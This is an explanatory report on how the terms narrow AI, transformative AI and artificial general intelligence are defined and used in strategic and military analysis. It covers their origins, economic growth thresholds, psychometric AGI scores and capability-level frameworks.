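# Narrow, transformative and general AI: how the categories are defined and used in strategic analysis

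## What do narrow, transformative and general AI mean, and where do the terms come from?

Researchers, governments and military analysts use the terms narrow AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and transformative AI to discuss what artificial intelligence can do and what it might lead to. A narrow AI system is built for, or competent at, one task or a small set of tasks, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. AGI matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though authors define the exact threshold differently. Transformative AI changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, regardless of how it works.

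The three terms classify AI by different criteria, so they are not levels on a single scale. "Narrow" describes scope, or how many kinds of task a system covers. "General", in AGI, compares a system with people. "Transformative" describes effects on society, which nobody could establish by examining the system alone. A program that beats every living chess player outperforms people but is still narrow. A hypothetical assistant that attempted every office job and did them all badly would have very broad scope but would not be AGI.

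Superintelligence and general-purpose technology are related terms that come up often. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly all domains. Like AGI, it is defined by comparison with human abilities, but at a higher level. In economics, a general-purpose technology is one, such as electricity, that improves over time and spreads through most of the economy. The label applies to a whole technology rather than a single machine. Most electric motors do one job, but electricity still changed nearly every industry. AI could likewise be a general-purpose technology even if every AI system were narrow. A general-purpose *model*, by contrast, is a single trained AI model that people can use for many tasks. The familiar example is the large language model, which learns from huge quantities of text and can then summarise, translate, answer questions or write computer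 code.

Two analysts who agree on the facts could still reach different conclusions about the military balance because they define AI differently. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. It cites work by Murdick and others showing that an analyst's definition of "AI research" affects which measures the analyst uses, and so which country appears to be ahead. It also cites evidence that AI researchers tend to define AI by technical function while policymakers tend to define it by human-like performance, which may steer policy towards future threats.

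### Strong and weak AI: a claim about minds

The oldest of these distinctions comes from philosophy and causes a good deal of the confusion. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, separated "weak" from "strong" AI. Weak AI, in his sense, is the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, for instance because they let psychologists state and test hypotheses precisely. Strong AI is the view that a computer running the right program literally has a mind and understands things. Both are claims about what a running program amounts to, not types of machine.

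Searle accepted the weak claim and attacked the strong one with a thought experiment, the Chinese room. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he could not read, and English rules for matching some symbols with others. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to pass symbols back. He gets so good at this that his answers look exactly like a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it understands nothing either. One reply was that the man is only part of a larger system, and the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still not understand any Chinese.

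This report does not need to settle that dispute, because its outcome makes no difference to capability. In the thought experiment, Searle assumes that the system performs as well as a native speaker and asks whether it understands the language. If he is right, a machine that understands nothing could in principle plan better than every general staff in the world. His distinction is therefore independent of the one between narrow and general systems.

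People mix the two up anyway, partly because of how the vocabulary developed. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Goertzel recalls that the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for roughly what Goertzel now calls AGI, and "narrow AI" for its opposite. Goertzel objected to "strong AI" because it already had a philosophical meaning and because its natural opposite, "weak", seemed needlessly insulting to the builders of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov.

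The same confusion appears in military writing. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, treats "superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence" as one thing, defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant domains, and gives "strong AI" as another synonym. An officer who learns the terms this way will mistake a warning about human-level machines for one about vastly superhuman machines. These are different planning problems, and they may arrive years apart, if both arrive.

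### Two origins for "AGI"

The earliest use of "artificial general intelligence" that Goertzel knows of is in a paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud wrote it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of tiny self-copying machines to build things atom by atom. He mainly worried that such machines would let rival states multiply their arsenals in days. He argued that advanced AI could produce much the same danger even if the nanotechnology never worked.

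Gubrud's definition covers systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. He added that they need not copy the brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace human intelligence in tasks ranging from organising a mine or a factory to piloting an aircraft, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle.

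Much of Gubrud's argument depends on the military clause. He argues that people limit how much a country can produce and how hard it can fight, because they get tired, make mistakes and sometimes resist being sent into senseless wars. Computers had already multiplied what engineers and commanders could do, but they could not yet replace the human brain across all tasks. Once they could, a state could have a war machine that was "fully automated and can be ordered into action without delay or resistance". Roughly equal rivals would then feel pressure to start a military build-up first, since the side that hesitated might fall too far behind to recover. A better chess program, or even a better missile-guidance program, would not create that situation, because people would still limit everything else. So generality in Gubrud's sense means that a commander no longer needs a person for any step.

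He also put less weight on the comparison with humans than his definition suggests. He thought AI systems would realistically be only roughly human-like and would develop through varied and unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence". This is a problem for any plan that waits for a machine to become exactly as capable as a person.

The term spread by a separate route. Around 2002 Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI research under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he liked it better than the other suggestions. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years afterwards. (Goertzel dates the book to 2005; IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence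 (AGI)?* dates it to 2007.)

In the opening chapter of *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel contrasted AGI with "narrow AI", by which they meant programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess, medical diagnosis or driving. They criticised the field's research priorities, arguing that it had begun with general intelligence as its goal, found the problem very hard, and retreated to specialised programs in the belief that these would add up to general intelligence. Pennachin and Goertzel doubted that specialised programs would do so.

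Like Gubrud's AGI, theirs solves varied problems in varied domains, but it also controls itself autonomously and has "its own thoughts, worries, feelings". Gubrud explicitly did not require feelings, and strategic analysis does not need them. Later usage has mostly followed his definition. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the common definition as a hypothetical system at least as capable as people at nearly all cognitive tasks, with no requirement that it have an inner life.

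Goertzel concedes that no real intelligence will ever be totally general, and he and Pennachin point out that people are not especially general either, since much of human ability is specialised for things like vision, movement and social life. Goertzel (2007) placed AGI somewhere between narrow AI and a *totally* general intelligence. Mathematicians can describe the latter, but by the estimates he cites it would need more computing power than the physical universe contains. The "general" in AGI is therefore defined by comparison with people. The section on what would count as AGI discusses which people and tasks to use in that comparison, and how to test it.

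Security scholars have since returned to the term. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on competition over AGI, particularly between the United States and China. Its contributors consider whether the greater danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself, a question close to Gubrud's original concern.

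### Transformative AI: judging by the effect

The third term, transformative AI, came from grant-making. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, was explaining why the risks of advanced AI might deserve a large share of its attention. Whether a machine resembled a human mind did not matter for that purpose. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a longer definition with more concrete thresholds, which the next section examines.

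Karnofsky chose the term "transformative AI" to be more inclusive than "AGI" or "superintelligence", which both require abilities across a wide range of domains. He wanted it to include systems that lack many human abilities but still cause enormous change through the few things they do better than people. His reasons were that such systems could bring benefits and dangers different from those of a superintelligence, and that they could come about in many ways, some of which might not require reproducing most of what a human brain does.

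In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) warn against using only older terms such as "human-level AI" and "AGI", which imply that most of our concern should go to systems that are human-like or sufficiently general. An analyst who accepts this will watch for a machine that can do everything, and may pay too little attention to one that does two or three things extraordinarily well.

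"Transformative" can also mislead, because people already use the word for much smaller changes. Consultants, for example, call cloud computing transformative. Open Philanthropy later published a note clarifying that it meant change of "extremely large magnitude", not what people usually mean by "transformative technologies" or a "4th industrial revolution". A general-purpose technology may also fall short of that magnitude, since it can spread through most of an economy and raise productivity for decades without remaking civilisation.

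### Three ways to be narrow

The term "narrow" covers at least three situations. A system can be narrow because its makers built it for one task, because it performs well on only a few tasks, or because its owner uses it for only one.

For a long time hardly anyone needed to separate these senses of "narrow". IBM built Deep Blue to play chess, which was also what it was good at and what IBM used it for. The Stanford team whose self-driving car won the DARPA Grand Challenge, a race organised by the Pentagon's research agency, also built a machine that did one thing. Goertzel used both as his standard examples of narrow AI, and they fit the label in every sense.

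Even an early AI system could be general in design but narrow in competence. The General Problem Solver was a famous attempt at a program that could take any goal, break it into subgoals and solve those in turn. Pennachin and Goertzel report that in practice it solved simple puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, and that its rigid method limited what else it could handle.

Large language models usually have broad abilities, even when they are used for a narrow task. For example, an intelligence agency might use a capable commercial model only to sort incoming reports by region and urgency. Whether this counts as narrow AI depends on whether the term refers to the model's abilities or its use.

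The company that trained the model intended customers to use it for many things, so it was not designed as narrow AI. Training consisted largely of one task, predicting the next piece of text, but that doesn't make the model narrow, because the text covered nearly every subject people write about and predicting it well takes many skills.

The model that sorts the reports is not narrow by competence either, because it could also translate them, summarise them, or write a program to search the archive. Instructing it to sort reports does not remove those abilities. It would be narrow if the agency had retrained it so heavily on sorting that it lost its other skills.

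By use, yes. It sorts reports, and the agency asks nothing else of it.

So the system is narrow only in the third sense, which is the least informative about the machine because it describes a decision the agency can reverse. An official could turn the sorter of intelligence reports into a translator or a drafter of briefings by changing its instructions and perhaps some permissions, whereas engineers would have had to write a different program to make Deep Blue sort reports. If an analyst finds that each of a rival's AI deployments is confined to one task, that shows how the rival currently uses AI, but not that it has only narrow AI. What the rival could field next month depends on the underlying models.

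The same holds for what can go wrong. A faulty chess program plays bad chess, whereas a general-purpose model given a single assignment is limited to it by instructions and access controls, which somebody has to maintain. If the agency connects its sorter to email and databases, the worst case depends on what the model can do with those connections, even if the agency intends it only to sort reports.

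This ambiguity is a more serious problem in rules. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Outer Space Treaty banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and that the Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically placing them in orbit. An arms-control agreement that exempted "narrow" AI could have a similar loophole. If its drafters meant narrow competence but a signatory read the word as meaning narrow use, the signatory could claim the exemption for almost any general-purpose model by assigning it a single task.

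### Narrow and transformative at once

One of Karnofsky's own examples resembles the report sorter. He suggested that AI might bring about a dramatic leap in surveillance by reducing the labour needed to interpret large amounts of data. Governments can already collect more messages, images and recordings than their staff could ever examine. If a state gave many copies of one model the single task of examining them, it might watch its whole population, or a rival's armed forces, more thoroughly than any earlier state could. Such a system could be transformative despite its narrow task, though Karnofsky said this would depend on how it played out.

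That example relies on the third sense of "narrow", since the model itself might be capable of much more. The point also holds in the stricter senses. Karnofsky also imagined systems that speed up progress in certain highly important areas of science while remaining limited elsewhere. A program that could design new materials and do nothing else would be narrow by design, by competence and by use. If those materials led to a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, the program would be no closer to AGI than Deep Blue was, but it would still be transformative AI.

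AI could also be general without being transformative, though this is less likely. Karnofsky expected that anything deserving the name AGI would probably, but not definitely, be transformative. One of his more detailed criteria for transformative AI is that it can do the work of most of the world's jobs at roughly the cost of employing people. A machine that matched people at every cognitive task but cost a thousand times a human salary to run would be a major scientific achievement, but most employers would keep hiring humans.

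The three terms therefore do not form a single scale, although some strategic writing puts narrow and general AI at opposite ends of one. The surveillance system has no proper place on such a scale because its assigned task puts it at the narrow end, while its consequences could put it beyond a general system that was too expensive for anyone to use.

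## What makes an AI transformative, and how large must the change be?

Whether the surveillance system counts as transformative depends on how much change the term requires, and writers on AI disagree widely about that. Some accept one irreversible change in a single field, such as warfare, while others require AI to change civilisation as thoroughly as farming or factories did, a standard that electricity would not meet.

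### Karnofsky's threshold

Karnofsky set the bar high. His short definition, a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution, leaves a great deal to judgement, so he added a longer one. An AI satisfies it by meeting any of these tests:

- It could do everything human scientists do, with no human help, in developing another technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of a transition on that scale.
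- It could perform the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs, or for over half of the world's wages, unaided and at about the cost of employing people.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as a very advanced surveillance system or autonomous weapon might be.

Before a revolution has taken place, only the jobs-and-wages test could show whether an AI is transformative. The tests for science and for weapons or surveillance require that a revolution has already happened and that people agree on what caused it.

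The jobs test specifies a date because economies create new jobs as machines take over old ones. If the test referred to "current" jobs instead, AI could take over a tenth of all jobs every decade and never meet it, because people would find new work each time and AI would never reach half of the jobs they held at that moment. The share of jobs AI can do can also differ from the share of wages those jobs pay. An AI that did well-paid office work but could not farm or clean might cover over half of the world's wages while most of the world's workers kept their jobs.

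Karnofsky thought an AI meeting the longer definition would quite likely meet the short one, though neither strictly implies the other. A machine able to do most jobs might exist for years while laws or habit kept people in those jobs. During those years it would meet the longer definition but not the short one, because the revolution would not have happened yet.

To show how much change it had in mind, Open Philanthropy charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change after the first industrial revolution was much larger than the changes caused by the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars or the later waves of industrialisation.

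### Three levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wanted terms that also covered smaller changes. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, they first describe all transformative change as "practically irreversible", meaning that no group could undo it, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. For example, abolishing electricity now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life, and no great power can go back to planning wars as if nuclear weapons did not exist.

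Irreversibility alone would be a low bar. The QWERTY keyboard layout, patented in 1878, has been almost impossible to replace, but few people would say it transformed society. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore also consider how broad a change is (how many parts of life it affects) and how extreme it is, and they distinguish three levels.

| Level | Change the AI could bring | Historical comparison |
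|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible, mainly in one domain, such as warfare or education | The effect of nuclear weapons on warfare |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible, and broad enough to affect most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Also extreme enough to shift the main measures of human progress and well-being, or to reverse trends that seemed permanent | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

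Karnofsky therefore uses "transformative" for what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call *radically* transformative. If intelligence analysts conclude that AI will matter about as much as electricity did, they are predicting AI that is transformative on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale but falls short of Karnofsky's definition.

The narrow level is the easiest to reach. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought it plausible that existing AI could reach it without further technical advances, if states used it widely enough for surveillance or built swarms of lethal drones. But "narrowly" is a poor guide to how bad the results could be. The scale treats breadth and extremity as rising together, for what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call pragmatic reasons, although they are separate dimensions. It therefore has no natural place for an extreme change confined to one domain, the kind a defence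 ministry worries about most. Nuclear weapons changed one domain, yet a nuclear war would damage nearly every measure of human welfare. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge that a critic could argue that AI surveillance might entrench authoritarian rule, or that autonomous weapons might bring about a great-power war, with consequences far outside policing or the military.

AI also does not have to move through the levels in order. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare but did not lead directly to a broader transformation. A sudden technical advance could also have radical effects without a smaller transformation beforehand as a warning. An analyst who plans to wait until AI has had an effect comparable to electricity's before worrying about one comparable to the industrial revolution's is assuming a sequence that may not occur.

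### Half of all useful work

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people attending three AI conferences in 2018 for *Forecasting Transformative AI*. They used a numerical threshold, which is easier to put in a questionnaire than a historical comparison, and defined transformative AI as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing humans in at least 50% of economically useful work. The definition covers AGI, but also narrow systems that reach the threshold together. For example, one program might draft contracts, another drive lorries and a third read scans. They noted in a footnote that AI strategists had reached no consensus on how much change the term should require.

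Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked respondents when it would be feasible for AI systems to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people are currently paid to do, at or above the level of a typical human. The median respondent judged that AI could already feasibly do 21.5% of these tasks, even though people were still being paid to do them. The definition requires AI to have replaced people, and a forecast of when AI could do half of all paid tasks does not tell us when that will happen.

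The 50% threshold also has no time limit. Over the past two centuries, machines took over most of the farm work that once occupied the majority of people, and new occupations developed over several generations. AI that replaced half of today's work would meet the definition whether it did so at that pace, which would give governments decades to adjust, or in ten years, which would create an emergency.

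### The growth definition and its arithmetic

Expressing the change as a growth rate specifies how fast it must happen. Forecasters often translate Karnofsky's definition into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked. For an economy growing at 3% a year, a tenfold acceleration means growth of 30% a year.

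An economy growing at a yearly rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 3%, this is 0.693 / 0.0296, or about 23 years. At 30%, it is 0.693 / 0.262, or about 2.6 years.

| Yearly growth | Years to double | Size after ten years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.07% | 34 | 1.2 |
| 3% | 23 | 1.3 |
| 7% | 10 | 2.0 |
| 18% | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |

An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. In the same period, an economy growing at 30% a year expands more than 400-fold. If two rivals started with economies of equal size and only one moved from 3% to 30% growth, its economy would be about ten times the size of the other's after a decade, which would be enough to upset most military balances.

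The multiplier has to be applied to a baseline growth rate. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) puts the historical trend of world growth at 2.07% a year, so a tenfold threshold would be about 21%. In one of its scenarios, growth rises to 18%, which would double world output roughly every four years but still narrowly miss that threshold. In its modest scenario, based on the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimates, AI adds only 1.25% to output in total over ten years. If that pace continued indefinitely, world output would double in about 32 years instead of 34.

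Economists have also proposed a much lower bar. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets the threshold at total factor productivity growth of at least three to five times its historical average. RAND describes total factor productivity as the part of labour productivity growth not explained by improvements in the quality of labour or increases in capital per worker.

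In a hypothetical economy that grows at 3% a year, with one percentage point coming from total factor productivity, multiplying that point by three to five would raise overall growth to between 5% and 7%, before counting any extra investment it encouraged. The economy would double in size in 10 to 14 years, which is very fast for a rich country. An AI with this effect could pass the test for being transformative that is based on productivity growth, yet fall far short of the one that requires 30% growth.

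### How economists used the word in 2025 and 2026

The same three economists described transformative AI quite differently for a conference they organised on the subject at Stanford in September 2025. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek call it a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase they borrow from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. They mean millions of systems, each at least as able as the most brilliant people at nearly every kind of thinking and running 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. They asked contributors to assume that this technology existed and to work out what would follow.

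This definition describes what the machines can do and leaves their effects open. That is sensible for an economist. If "transformative" meant "causes much faster growth", transformative AI would speed up growth by definition, yet economists disagree about whether such machines would do so. As Agrawal and colleagues recount, the economist Ben Jones argued in his contribution that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit the pace of innovation even if machine intelligence were unlimited. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* also starts with systems that can automate essentially all work. It concludes that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, while automating research might not do so by itself.

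The label now covers smaller changes as well. In the extreme scenario of Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030, which adds about 7% a year over four years.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) conflates capability with effect. It defines transformative AI as algorithms that let machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans, then quotes Karnofsky's definition as if it were equivalent, although his depends on the AI's effect. A program that could do only materials science, but revolutionised that field and through it the whole economy, would meet Karnofsky's definition but not the paper's.

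Their mathematical model makes clear what they care about, which is whether human thinking remains necessary. It combines human cognitive work *H* and AI into a total cognitive input *S*:

*S* = (β*H*^ω + (1 − β)*AI*^ω)^(1/ω)

Here β sets the weight on human work, and ω describes how easily AI can substitute for it. Suppose β is one half and *H* stays at 1. If ω is −1, *S* can never exceed 2, however much AI the economy adds, because people are a bottleneck. If ω is instead 1, *S* is the average of *H* and *AI*, so it rises without limit as AI grows, and would do so even with no human work. Growiec and colleagues place transformative AI in the range where ω is above zero and machines can do every essential task alone.

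That condition does not include a growth rate. Even when it holds, they expect physical capital, such as computing hardware and robots, to limit how fast the economy grows. So people could become unnecessary to production without the economy growing at 30% a year.

### "Transformative" as a level of capability

Strategic writing had its own definition of the word years earlier, based on capability. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018), an article about the military effects of narrow AI, places "transformative AI" on a spectrum between narrow systems and superintelligence. In this sense, AI is transformative if it can go beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, whether or not it has changed anything.

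An AI system can be transformative in one sense but not the other. A large language model can do more than a narrow task and is not superintelligent, so transformative AI in the capability sense arguably exists already. In Karnofsky's sense, it exists only if a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution follows, which nobody can yet confirm. Conversely, the program that revolutionises materials science remains at the narrow end of Horowitz's spectrum, however large its effects on the world.

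Horowitz's work shows how confusing this can be. He studies narrow AI, which on his spectrum excludes transformative AI. But he also compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, as does a July 2018 article from the think tank CNAS (2018). Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the same comparisons for the middle level of their scale, so on that scale an analyst who makes them is writing about transformative AI, whatever the article's title. The two labels are compatible because many narrow systems can together change most of society, as electric motors did.

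Horowitz may compare AI to electricity only because both have many uses, and he leaves open whether AI's effects will be revolutionary or incremental. On that reading, the comparison implies that AI will have broad effects, but not that the change will be irreversible. Readers are likely to infer more from it. An official would misunderstand the article by taking "narrow" to mean that the consequences will be small, or "electricity" to mean that machines will think like people.

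### What effect-based definitions gain and lose

A definition based on effects leaves the design open, so analysts who use one do not have to decide whether the transformation will come from one general model or many specialised ones. They can also discuss very large consequences with colleagues who think AGI is centuries away or impossible.

Whether AI meets a definition based on its actual effects can be confirmed only afterwards, and sometimes not even then. Karnofsky's tests for science, weapons and surveillance depend on identifying the main driver of a revolution, which can be hard. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone report that, after two centuries, there is still no consensus that any single technology caused the industrial revolution. They define their own levels by AI's *potential* to cause change, so that analysts can apply the label in advance. But the label then depends on a judgement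 about the future, on which competent people may differ.

The effects of AI also depend on people's decisions, so the same software could transform one country and barely affect another. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone observe that whether mass surveillance permanently strengthens authoritarian governments is more a political question than a technological one.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events that a single date for "transformative AI" would blur: a capability first exists, organisations put it into wide use, and society measurably changes. Productivity rose across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. AI may move faster, because companies can distribute software almost instantly, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But if AI followed electricity's course, a study with a short time horizon would miss most of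 the effect. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) points out that Acemoglu deliberately looked no more than ten years ahead. His low estimate is therefore evidence about the coming decade, but little evidence about whether AI will eventually pass Karnofsky's threshold.

Official statistics may lag even further. Coyle and Poquiz, two contributors to the Stanford conference, argued that GDP figures systematically miss some of AI's effects, including free digital goods and quality improvements in personalised services. A threshold stated in GDP growth would miss the same effects.

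The delay matters to strategists because a transformation can become unavoidable long before it shows up in the figures. Open Philanthropy suggests that the industrial revolution's eventual impact may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, when most of it had yet to occur. Given the gap between capability and effect, Sarma and colleagues argue that security measures should respond to what AI systems can do, since a dangerous capability can matter before anyone uses it widely. They think labour and education policy can follow the economic data.

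## What would count as artificial general intelligence?

Governments can respond to a worrying level of AI capability only if they can tell when a system has reached it, and there is no agreed way to tell whether a system is AGI. This became a pressing problem in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. OpenAI itself made no official declaration, according to *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026).

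Researchers have proposed many definitions of artificial general intelligence, which differ mainly in what they measure. Some concern paid work, while others concern mental abilities or how quickly a system learns something unfamiliar, so a model could easily satisfy one definition and fail another.

### Outperforming people at work

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anyone applying this definition must first decide what several of its terms mean. "Most" could mean most tasks, most jobs or most wages, and these can give different answers, as with Karnofsky's jobs test. "Work" might include nursing and plumbing, or only what people do at a computer. "Humans" might mean average workers or the best ones. The plural "systems" could also include a collection of specialised programs that outperform people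 only as a group, which few would call general intelligence.

METR's briefing defines "AGI" as AI able to do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, including complicated projects lasting months. AI could meet this definition long before it meets the one in OpenAI's Charter if robots improve slowly and the Charter is read as including physical work. Because METR's definition includes months-long projects, it also excludes a model that can do every hour-long task in a job but loses track of the whole project.

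Other economic definitions use money as the measure. METR cites two, one based on $100 billion in profits and the other, from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, based on world economic growth of 10%. Defining AGI by its effect on economic growth makes it a kind of transformative AI. The profit definition does not require generality. As Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Definition of AGI*, the iPhone generates billions without being generally intelligent.

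The wording of the Charter matters because one of OpenAI's promises depends on it. If a safety-conscious project whose values OpenAI trusted came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If OpenAI can choose what counts as AGI, it has much freedom over when it must keep that promise.

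### Ten cognitive abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's, without reference to the work it can do. To measure this, they draw on the tests that psychologists give to people. Their framework is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence built from over a century of statistical work on test results. The framework divides cognition into ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of an "AGI score".

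| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

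Hendrycks and colleagues divide each ability into narrower ones. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, is worth 10%: 2% for deduction, 4% for induction, 2% for working out what other people know or believe, 1% for planning and 1% for adaptation, which means inferring an unstated rule from feedback. GPT-5 scored 7%, with half the marks for induction, none for adaptation and full marks for the rest. The paper specifies the tasks but does not tie the score to a fixed set of questions. Graders can therefore use the best tests available at the time, and a company cannot simply train its model on the answers, but two graders may arrive at different totals.

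These scores describe models from 2023 and 2025. They are strikingly uneven, a pattern researchers call jaggedness. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. Neither model could reliably retain new experience, as a person does when they meet somebody on Monday and recall the name on Tuesday. Developers work around this weakness by giving a model a very long text to consult while it works. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and argue that it fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

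Adding up the ten scores can hide such a gap. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system could reach 90% with no long-term memory storage and still be badly impaired, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead combines the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. GPT-4 had full marks in four of the five parts of general knowledge and zero in the fifth, culture. An ordinary average gives it 80 out of 100. The geometric mean gives it 6.3, and would give it zero if the calculation didn't replace the zero for culture with a tiny positive number. GPT-5, with half marks for culture, gets 87.1. A score of 6.3 seems far too harsh a penalty for failing to recognise celebrities. A penalty that severe may be about right for memory, since a staff officer who forgot every order overnight would be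 of little use however well he reasoned.

A perfect score would also fall short of the Charter's definition because it would not show that a system can act autonomously. A machine might answer every question a psychologist could set and still be unable to run a project by itself. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that psychometric definitions exclude autonomous agency and leave open whether performing well when prompted is enough.

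The most useful part of the paper for strategists may be a list near its end, in which Hendrycks and colleagues name several kinds of strategically relevant AI that could arrive before or after AGI. One is "cyberwarfare AI", which could plan and carry out sophisticated campaigns against power grids or defence networks. Another could design and produce pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. A defence ministry that waited for an AI to reach an AGI score of 100% could face either of these threats first.

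### Performance crossed with generality

In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid called *Levels of AGI*. One axis is a system's performance, or "how it compares to human-level performance for a given task" (quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025). The other is its generality, the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen level of performance.

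| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Comparable to an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person |

Every level has a narrow and a general version. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) explain in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is "Virtuoso Narrow AI". Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI" because it could attempt a broad range of tasks but fell below the median skilled person on most of them. On this scheme, a form of AGI already existed in 2023. Any answer to when AGI will arrive therefore has to specify a level, and Competent AGI comes closest to what most people mean by the term.

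A small improvement can move a model up a general level. Suppose that, on a list of 100 tasks, a model beats 99% of skilled people at 30, matches the median at 15 and falls below it at 55. It reaches the median on only 45 tasks, so it is not yet Competent AGI. If engineers raise six of its weak tasks to the median, the count becomes 51 and the model qualifies, although it has hardly changed. Making it superhuman at its 30 best tasks would not change its general level. A different list of tasks could also give a different result for the same model.

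Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid allows only two degrees of generality, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes their alternative, which has five degrees based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. Using the percentiles properly also requires testing skilled adults on the same tasks as the machine. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind levels, argues that existing benchmarks neither cover the full breadth of human cognition nor offer robust comparisons with people. Until researchers collect that human comparison data, assigning a model to a general level is mostly a matter of judgement.

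### Learning something unfamiliar

A model trained on much of the internet has seen many test questions, so it can score well on them without understanding the subject. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to get around this problem. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as measuring generalisation on novel tasks "as opposed to skill at tasks that can be prepared for in advance".

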